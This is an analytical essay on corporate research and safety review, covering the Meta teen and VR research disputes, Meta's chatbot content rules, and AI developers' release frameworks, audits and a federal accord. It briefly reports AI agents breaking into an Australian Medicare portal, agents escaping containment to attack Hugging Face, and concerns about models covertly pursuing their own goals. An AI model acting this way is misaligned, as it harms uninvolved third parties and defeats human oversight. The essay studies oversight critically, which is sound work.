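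Google's best-known dispute was over papers, which reviewers see after the research is finished. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. According to Reuters, Google asked that at least three papers not cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told the researchers who wrote a paper on recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but also not to hide from the real challenges.

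Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, lost her job the same month. She and her co-authors had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training data. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru answered that she would agree only if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that otherwise she would discuss a date for leaving. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says she was fired.

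Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. Those could be ordinary scientific objections, but Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If authors leave out relevant work, reviewers normally ask them to add it. The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, which came out in March 2021.

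The dispute doesn't prove that Google was protecting its business, because the objections to the paper could have been purely scientific. It was impossible to tell, since a single secret review covered both scientific quality and the company's interests. If a company reviewed the two separately and named the reviewers who wrote the scientific comments, its researchers could at least respond to those comments.

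A company that suppresses a finished paper keeps outsiders from learning something it already knows. Meta's researchers describe interference much earlier, before anyone knows what the research will find.

### The Meta virtual reality studies

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents that included research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, later testified that after the leak Meta moved sensitive research on teenagers to a single team and reduced other employees' access to it, according to The Jerusalem Post. A Meta data analyst defended keeping research internal, telling a Tennessee jury that the leak had shown him how such work gets "misinterpreted and misrepresented," as Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports. That is a fair argument against publishing everything, but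 it doesn't justify keeping findings from the people who design the product.

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened, changed or stopped research on harm to children, much of it in virtual reality (VR). They supported this with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) summarized the disclosures in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that month, which describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking. According to one declaration, researchers surveying teenagers could not ask anything that might prompt talk of dieting or body image.

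#### What the researchers allege

The most detailed account comes from Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years and studied safety in VR. Sattizahn, in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, his written answers to senators, says that lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. He says they often told him:

- that he could not do certain studies at all, because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data;
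- that a study could not continue until he changed it to collect less incriminating data;
- that he could not analyze data in ways that might make the products look harmful;
- how to write and present his reports inside the company, so as to limit risk to Meta;
- which colleagues could see the findings.

He adds that lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published after Haugen's leak. When he and others objected, he says, lawyers warned them that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves.

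Sattizahn's most serious claim concerns an interview in Germany. The researchers were talking to a mother and her teenage son about VR when they heard about sexual harm to a younger child in the family. He says that Meta erased the record because it was "too risky."

*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* describes similar obstacles. Savage was the only researcher on her VR team who specialized in young users. When Meta wanted to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, it needed research on children aged 10 to 12. Savage says that lawyers took months to find a way for her to do it and never let her interview anyone under 13. She turned to public app reviews to find out how children were being hurt. She also proposed Project Horton, a study of how to establish users' ages, which Meta approved but did not run.

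#### Meta's denials and the replies

Meta told the Washington Post, which first reported the disclosures, that its lawyers give advice but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to do. It said the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false story. A spokesman said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022. The company neither confirmed nor disputed the researchers' account of the German interview. It said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with COPPA and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, because companies must delete information they collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

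Sattizahn replied that the six researchers had never said there was no safety research, and that they had done many of the 180 studies themselves. They objected to how lawyers had shaped those studies. Savage added that Meta can approve a study without carrying it out, as it did with Project Horton. Meta said it did not carry out the project because it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage says the parental tools were already on the market when Meta approved the project, and that children can easily give a false birth date.

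The figure of 180 studies, roughly one a week, is weak evidence for either side. It rules out a general ban on safety research, but nobody had claimed there was one. To judge the researchers' complaint, an outsider would need to know how many studies employees proposed, which ones lawyers changed, and what the refused ones would have examined.

Both sides overstate their case on privacy law. Sattizahn argues that neither COPPA nor the GDPR applied, since the team interviewed no child under 13 and collected nothing that would identify one. He is probably right about COPPA, which concerns information that online services collect from children. But the GDPR covers personal data about people of any age, whoever supplies it, and a recording in which an identified mother talks about her younger son may well identify him.

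Meta's defense has a different weakness. The rule its spokeswoman cited requires deletion when there is no parental consent, and both researchers say that the mother agreed to the interview. Even if Meta had to erase the recording, it could probably have protected the family by removing names and kept an anonymous note that a child had been sexually harmed in one of its products. The most useful question about the incident is whether Meta kept such a note, because deleting the finding itself would mainly protect the company.

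### What courts and released documents have added

The strongest confirmation comes from a case about teenagers on social media, not VR. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, and Meta tried to take back four documents it had already handed over, claiming they were privileged. In October 2025, Judge Williams read them and ruled that Meta could not take them back. Researchers had written the documents between November 2022 and July 2023, when families and school districts were already suing Meta in federal court over harm to teenagers.

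According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, two of the documents relay advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of the research that showed the company knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third discusses lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk it posed in lawsuits. The fourth describes advice on a presentation for executives about harmful content that teenagers saw. Meta did not dispute the documents' accuracy.

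Judge Williams relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. Some courts, including hers, extend the exception to other serious misconduct, such as interfering with a trial. She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she noted that she was not deciding whether Meta had actually done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

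Other judges have been more protective of Meta's lawyers. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to four documents about Meta's research on young users, apparently the same ones. In June a federal magistrate judge rejected another attempt by the states to use the exception, but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The District of Columbia's highest court refused in July to overturn Judge Williams's order. Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reports that the court said Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to relief, which is not an endorsement of her reasoning.

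These judges disagree about whether the advice must stay secret, but their rulings don't cast doubt on whether lawyers gave it. Meta's side also has a serious legal argument. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which filed a brief in the case, warns in *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege* that companies depend on candid assessments of legal risk. If every warning that a report could hurt the company in court counted as evidence of fraud, lawyers would stop giving warnings. But a lawyer can warn a researcher that a finding is legally risky without asking her to remove it.

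The states' own case went to trial in Oakland in August 2026 under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who took a more practical approach. Meta wanted to prevent Sattizahn from testifying about its lawyers. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers refused to block all of that testimony. In her view, a lawyer who comments on research still in progress is giving business advice, which privilege doesn't protect. She did protect one exhibit that was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that research on VR was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. A Los Angeles judge had already restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a similar case.

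Gonzalez Rogers gave a hypothetical that anyone auditing a company could use. A researcher writes report A, a lawyer privately tells him to change it, and the company circulates report A1. The lawyer's message may be privileged, but the researcher can still testify about what was in report A.

The trial's clearest evidence concerned a July 2023 presentation on young people's well-being, prepared for Mosseri and other Instagram leaders. Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) reports that newly unredacted messages discussed changes employees made after in-house lawyers reviewed the slides. The messages mentioned "litigation risk" and avoiding "more facebook files," the press's name for Haugen's leak. According to Michigan Public (2026), lawyers had advised the team to limit the data Mosseri would see to limit his legal exposure.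 Instagram's director of product design acknowledged that his team removed safety data. Mosseri testified that he had never encouraged anyone to hide information from him, and Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* quotes his reaction to the lawyer's advice.

Mosseri may well have been telling the truth. A company's lawyers can keep its leaders uninformed without being asked to, if they treat what a leader knows as a liability. In this case the lawyers' advice would have left the person with the most power over Instagram knowing less about its risks to teenagers.

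The table separates the main claims by how well the evidence supports them.

| Claim | Meta's position | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers advised staff to remove or limit research on teenagers | Lawyers only advise and never edit results | Documents that a judge read and whose accuracy Meta did not dispute |
| Staff removed safety data from a presentation for Instagram's head | Mosseri says he did not know about the lawyer's advice | Testimony by the design director and internal messages |
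| Lawyers stopped or reshaped VR studies of harm to children | Research leaders decide which studies to do | Sworn statements and exhibits, but no court finding |
| Meta erased the record of the German interview because it was risky | Neither confirmed nor disputed, and privacy law would have required it | Sworn statements, but no court finding |

The documents about Instagram make the claims about VR more believable, because in the same years the same company's lawyers were giving the kind of advice that Sattizahn and Savage describe. They don't prove what happened to any particular VR study.

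In Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia on August 26, 2026, so no jury decided the question. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the company agreed to pay at least $12 billion and accept an independent auditor. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to plan a correction, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. According to Scientific American, the settlement will also create a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. Research that Meta doesn't control would avoid much of the problem, provided the foundation can get Meta's data.

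JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says that the auditor will have access only to relevant records that are not privileged. The auditor will therefore see less if Meta can route more of its research through lawyers.

More documents have come out since the settlement. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that, according to filings unredacted in October 2026, Meta turned down employees' proposals to study how social media affects teenagers' health. The filings also describe an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health.

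### Chatbot rules that the lawyers approved

Legal review can also fail by letting too much through. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," an internal Meta document for staff and contractors on what the company's AI chatbots could say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

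Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about these passages, the company removed them and said they were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. A spokesman also admitted that the company had inconsistently enforced its rules against sexual roleplay with minors.

"Erroneous" is a strange description of text that several departments had approved. Someone had drawn a line at age 13 and written examples on each side of it, so the text was not a typing mistake. Most likely, each approver answered a narrower question than the one that mattered. A lawyer who asks only whether a sentence breaks a law, or whether Meta could defend it in court, can approve things that parents would not accept.

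Meta had some idea of what parents would accept. The U.S. Senate letter cites a Meta survey from December 2023 or earlier in which parents asked for more controls on generative AI because they worried about inappropriate content. The letter doesn't say whether the people who approved the standards had seen it.

The standards are weak evidence that review drifts toward protecting the company from liability, because the approved text protected neither children nor Meta. It led to a public scandal, and senators demanded the company's research on children and chatbots. The standards are strong evidence, however, that approval by lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist does not amount to review on behalf of the people affected. A reviewer who had to ask what would happen to an 11-year-old who read the text would probably have objected to the first example.

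### Signs that lawyers are running the review

Outsiders seldom see a company's research files, but auditors, regulators and the company's own researchers do. Four things are worth checking, and none requires reading privileged advice.

An organization chart does little to show who can stop a study. Meta says that its research leaders decide, while Savage says that research leaders told her team to defer to the lawyers. An auditor can test such claims by asking for a study from the past two years that went ahead against a lawyer's advice. If nobody can find one, the lawyers' advice is working as a veto, regardless of the policy. The auditor should then ask whether anyone whose job is to protect users can overrule the lawyers.

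To check whether lawyers edit findings, an auditor can choose ten reports on harm to users and compare the researcher's first full draft with the version that colleagues received, as in the judge's example of A and A1. The important changes are removed results and charts that combine teenagers with adults when the draft showed them separately. Corrections and softer adjectives matter little. The auditor should also ask the researchers privately whether they think the final version is accurate. If no first drafts survive, the auditor should find out who decided to delete them.

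**Whether results reach product teams.** The people who could fix a problem should be able to say what the last few studies of it found. If they can't, the auditor can compare who receives reports on harm with who receives reports on minor design questions, such as the color of a button. Some restriction is justified because a report may contain users' private stories, but the summary rarely needs to be kept from the team that built the feature.

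A company's review is easier to judge if someone logs the studies it stops, because the approved studies are the ones a company will tell the public about, as Meta did with its 180. Suppose, hypothetically, that employees proposed 100 studies in two years and the company approved 90. If 20 of the proposals were about harm to users and the company refused 8 of those, it refused 40 percent of the studies of harm and only 2.5 percent of the others.

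A company may have an innocent reason for refusing studies of harm, since they often involve distressed or very young people and need more care. The log should therefore record the reason for each refusal and whether the reviewers suggested a safer version. It should also include studies that researchers abandoned after months of legal questions, because a long enough delay stops a study as effectively as a refusal. Research staff should keep the log as a routine business record, because if the lawyers commission it, the company may be able to claim that it is privileged.

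## Judging safety review before an AI model is released

Meta's lawyers were reviewing research on people who already used the company's products. A safety review has to protect people who may never use the model, such as patients at a hospital that criminals use it to attack. Section 46.111 lists what an IRB must find before it approves a study, but no US regulation lists what reviewers must find before a model is released, so developers write their own rules. They publish these rules, which lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did.

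### From capability tests to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the usual steps. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so some details may have changed.

OpenAI's framework covers three abilities: helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold, for models that make an existing danger considerably worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that create an unprecedented danger. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it can attack reasonably well-defended computer systems from start to finish, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also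 need them during development.

A new model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests such as laboratory studies by outsiders.
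3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a report on safeguards. It lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, what would block each of them, how well that works and how much risk remains.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and recommends a release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.
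6. A safety committee of the board of directors can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The person who decides at step 5 also appoints the advisory group's members to one-year terms and picks its chair. That person may decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by delaying its advice.

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic reviews its models in a Risk Report published every three to six months rather than at each release. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some that only its staff use. A much more capable model also gets its own analysis when it comes out. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide what to release. Afterward, the report goes to the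 board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers create the same risk anyway.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works much like OpenAI's. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff write a structured argument that it is safe enough, and internal bodies review that argument before an external launch.

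| | IRB | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Committee the institution appoints | Committee of leaders the chief executive appoints | Staff experts, then two officers | Internal bodies |
| Outsiders | At least one member | None required, though the group may consult experts | Reviewers who comment in some cases but have no vote | None required |
| Who can refuse | The committee, and officials cannot override it | The chief executive or a delegate; directors may reverse the decision | The chief executive and the scaling officer; directors and the Trust in one case | Internal bodies |
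| Whose harm counts | Participants' | The public's, if it is enormous | The public's, if it is catastrophic | The public's, if it is severe |
| What the public can read | Usually nothing | Test results and reasoning for major releases, with redactions | Redacted reports, with a brief reason for most redactions | Summaries of test results |

No official can overrule an IRB's refusal, but OpenAI can release a model that its advisory group has found too dangerous. The group is therefore more like the Zurich ethics committee, except that OpenAI's directors can intervene afterward.

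Safety review is much better than IRB review at deciding whose harm counts, because the companies doing it consider what might happen to people outside the research, including those in other countries. IRBs are mostly told to leave those harms out.

### What drift would look like

If a developer's safety review had come to focus on the company's own risks, it would pay most attention to harms that people could trace to the company, because those lead to lawsuits and scandals. It would keep its scope narrow, because every danger it covers can delay a release. It would produce many documents, as university compliance offices did, and it would be slow to tell outsiders about accidents.

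#### Traceable harms

The evidence on traceable harms is mixed. OpenAI's most formal review centers on bioweapons and self-improving AI, which nobody has sued over, and the company handles smaller harms through other processes. Families have sued OpenAI over the suicides of people who used its chatbot, so a company that thought only about lawsuits would center its most formal review on such deaths.

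But OpenAI's criteria for choosing risk categories do exclude harms that are spread thinly. A danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. Political manipulation that shifts a few opinions a day would fail at least one of these tests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't meet the criteria. OpenAI also said persuasion needs solutions across society, a reason unrelated to liability. It kept separate rules against using its products for political manipulation, but those rules don't require the advisory group to review persuasion before a release.

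#### Narrow scope

OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model helped criminals shut down hospital computers, and 300 patients died and the damage came to $40 billion, the harm would fall well short of both thresholds.

In the earlier example, volunteers' voices trained a model to detect depression, and employers later used it to screen out job applicants. An IRB would disregard the harm to these applicants as too remote, and a safety review would disregard it as too small. Many of the harms that AI systems cause must be missed for the same reasons, since neither kind of review was designed to catch them.

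Scope also depends on the law. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act. According to the May 2026 announcement, it covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the framework it wrote for its own purposes. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025, a few months after OpenAI removed persuasion, so a developer can evidently include it by choice. In OpenAI's case, legal pressure made a review broader, the opposite of the concern that lawyers will narrow reviews.

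#### Deciding that a model needs no review

A company can avoid safety review entirely by deciding that a model doesn't need it. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that approved new models on safety grounds. Keach Hagey, who reported on OpenAI for *The Wall Street Journal* and wrote a 2025 book about its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of the company's main model. By her account, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need the board's approval. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who was confused about where Altman had got that impression. In a recorded deposition shown in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Murati testified that what Altman had told her about the lawyers' view of a new model was not true.

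The account comes largely from Murati, who had also given OpenAI's directors some of the complaints that led to Altman's brief removal that November. If she is right, an executive invoked the lawyers' authority to avoid a review that the lawyers themselves weren't trying to avoid. This can be effective because people in a hurry can easily mistake legal advice that a safety review isn't required for a judgment about safety.

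The 2025 framework deals with part of this problem by having the Safety Advisory Group make the final decision when it is unclear whether a model needs review. This is an improvement, but someone still has to bring such cases to the group, and leadership may act without it.

#### Paperwork

In 2024 Anthropic checked how well it had followed the first version of its policy. The lapses it listed, which Anthropic (2026) still has on its website, were mostly procedural:

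- it had finished a round of tests three days late;
- it had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy to match;
- some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability;
- one set of tests wasn't designed to leave the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four departures from its policy posed minimal risk. The third matters most, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's ability can make a dangerous model look safe. The company responded to it by tracking the gaps. For the other three, it changed or clarified the policy, including by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Some of this was sensible, since rushing a test to meet a deadline helps nobody. But a university can't relax the Common Rule after missing one of its requirements.

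Anthropic now pays an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy says this check is not about "substantive outcomes". The federal advisory committee saw the same bias toward procedure in inspections of IRBs.

Sahoo and colleagues use "laundering" for the danger that a record of ethical review can take the place of a changed decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes claims that critics could prove false, which a company that wanted documents only for show would avoid. It spends about 60 pages on whether Anthropic's models might secretly pursue goals of their own. Most of those pages contain an argument in eight claims and a list of ways it could be wrong, such as models having stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. One could still suspect laundering because the section is so long and the report includes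 a review of it by Claude, Anthropic's own model. But length is not a bad sign here, as it would be in a consent form, which patients have to read.

#### Late disclosure

The prediction about late disclosure is the best supported. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in the magazine Information Age, reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

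OpenAI may have delayed to protect itself, or because it noticed the breach late or needed time to work out whose system the agent had entered. To tell which, an investigator needs to know when the agent broke in, when anyone at OpenAI knew, and when OpenAI told the portal's owner. A long gap between the last two would be hard to defend. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. That is more openness than IRBs usually show, but it came months after most of the incidents.

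Another case shows why a review held just before release comes too late for some people. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when AI agents regained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts more than 17,000 actions in the weekend-long attack. Hugging Face reported it to the police. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in the test, and OpenAI's decisions about how to confine and supervise the model mattered more to them than any decision about its release.

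IRB rules are better here, at least as written, because they require prompt reporting of unanticipated problems involving risks to "others", which would include Hugging Face. The campaign group adds that state attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions of this kind when it restructured, and that its nonprofit parent kept control of them. If so, officials with legal powers could ask for the three dates.

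### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets it if, for example, Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have had, and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. If a Risk Report covers a model that meets the threshold, and the report's redactions keep outside researchers from judging its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete copy and publish comments.

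Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. A company that wanted to keep outsiders away would have a reason to understate how much its research was speeding up.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In its review of the August Risk Report, also published in November, METR said the report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, and that it based this more on what it expected from future models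 and on its overall rate of progress than on what it had observed in current models.

The August report therefore erred in the company's favor on the one measurement that could bring in outside reviewers. The evidence for the error is strong, but it doesn't establish a motive. The error could reflect drift or an honest mistake, since acceleration is hard to measure and some of it may have happened between August and October. Anthropic let METR look at its internal data and then conceded the main point within a week, and a company set on hiding the acceleration would have done neither.

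The redactions are harder to judge. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published assessment, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. If that is true, the redactions protect the public from a faster race. They also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, and its policy allows redactions for both reasons. A coder sorting conditions by who benefits would have to mark the redactions as benefiting both the public and the company.

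Anthropic could show the evidence to a government body that doesn't build models and has a duty to keep secrets. That would give nothing to competitors, so a company worried only about a race would have little reason to refuse, and a refusal would suggest another motive.

### How the rules have changed

The companies keep old versions of their policies, so anyone can check whether these have drifted.

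Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this changed in the February 2026 version. Anthropic now says it can't commit to the strongest protections on its own, because if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises that if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

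That argument could be right, but a company would also make it if keeping the promise had begun to hurt its business. Later revisions strengthened oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review and to veto the choice of reviewers. On paper, Anthropic's review now gets more outside scrutiny but has less power to stop anything.

OpenAI's record is mixed as well. The 2025 version of its safety framework dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks and gave less priority to safety drills. OpenAI said that continuous testing of its safeguards would hold up better over time. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team that tested its models for dangerous abilities. The work reportedly moved into other groups as part of a reorganization ahead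 of a public share sale. The tests may continue, but testers who report to a product's managers have a harder time failing it.

In August, OpenAI faced the strictest rule in its framework, which requires it to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified what protection would be adequate. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. By September 1 it was sure that Astra had, and in *Path to Astra* it described the stronger safeguards under which it would release the model.

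Much of this counts in OpenAI's favor. It applied its most inconvenient label to its own product, and it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes a pause in training and new monitoring that adds about 20 percent to computing overhead during development. But OpenAI was rewriting its standard when it already knew which model would have to meet it. An IRB applying the Common Rule could not rewrite that rule for a study its university was eager to start.

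### The case for the companies

The best reason to trust a company's safety review of its own model is that a catastrophe would hurt the company too. Its staff would be in danger like everyone else, and a disaster traced to its model would probably destroy the business. No developer would gain from a pandemic, whereas a drug company might gain from hiding a side effect.

A company shares the public's interest in preventing a disaster only up to a point, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a release by three months would cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. The public's expected gain is 0.004 × $5 trillion, or $20 billion. The company is worth $800 billion, so its own expected gain is at most 0.004 × $800 billion, or $3.2 billion. If the delay costs it $2 billion in sales, it will wait, and everyone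 is better off. If the delay costs $6 billion, a company that counts only its own losses will release the model, although the public would gain more than three times that amount from the delay. Competition makes this worse, because if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, waiting prevents less of the risk and loses the company more customers.

Fear of catastrophe should make a company careful up to a point, and real companies do seem to be. The clearest example came on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. No law required this, and Anthropic gave up money by doing it, which is better evidence of care than a policy document. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,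 2026) also proposes principles for legislation. Amodei runs Anthropic, and waiting would cost the company less if Congress required the same delays of its competitors.

Six days before the pause, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

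Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and they often own shares in the companies, so their doubts about a model's safety run against their own interests. But press reports that "many" employees are worried don't show how many, and worried people are more likely than contented ones to talk to reporters. A company could measure these doubts with an anonymous survey before each major release. If the formal review finds a model safe enough and a large fraction of the people who worked on it disagree, that is a warning sign. IRB review has no comparable step, since nobody polls a hospital's nurses before a trial.

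The employees' other idea, keeping the strongest models for internal use, deserves scrutiny because it avoids the harms that customers and journalists would see while the company still benefits from faster research. After the attack on Hugging Face, it is hard to argue that internal use harms no one outside the company, and Anthropic's reply was the right one.

### The White House accord and its auditors

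On September 29, 2026, President Trump and several AI executives announced a voluntary accord on safety standards. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg said there would be internal risk reviews and outside auditors.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when administration officials met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31,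 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, and one that hires an auditor on December 31 but gives it nothing to review until summer would still have met its commitment.

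An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is in the same position as an independent IRB that depends on sponsors' fees. Suppose an audit firm has a $3 million contract with a developer and thinks that an honest, harsh report carries a 20 percent chance of losing it. That report costs the firm $600,000 on average. A mild report carries a 1 percent chance that a disaster will ruin the firm, which is worth $20 million, so it costs $200,000 on average. The firm does better financially with the mild report, even if everyone in it would prefer to be honest. If the developer couldn't end the contract early, the harsh report would no longer carry the $600,000 expected loss, and the firm would do better by being honest.

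Readers can therefore learn more from the terms of the contract than from the auditor's reputation. METR has a good reputation, and it rightly discloses at the start of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post (METR, 2026). Some checking was reasonable, since METR had seen confidential material. But the communications department's job is to look after the company's image, and readers can't know what the post would have contained without its review.

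Newer review arrangements look better. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that METR and three other organizations will work inside the company, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in it, lets them publish anything that isn't confidential, and tries to avoid those whose income depends entirely on Anthropic "and similar companies". That last rule may become hard to keep, because if six developers hire safety auditors in the same month, some auditors will soon have no customers except AI developers.

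The independence of these audits depends partly on who can dismiss the auditor. A committee of independent directors is a better choice than the executives whose work the auditor checks. It also matters whether the auditor picks its own questions and can publish findings that the company disputes. If the company controls all of this, the audit is about as independent as an internal review.

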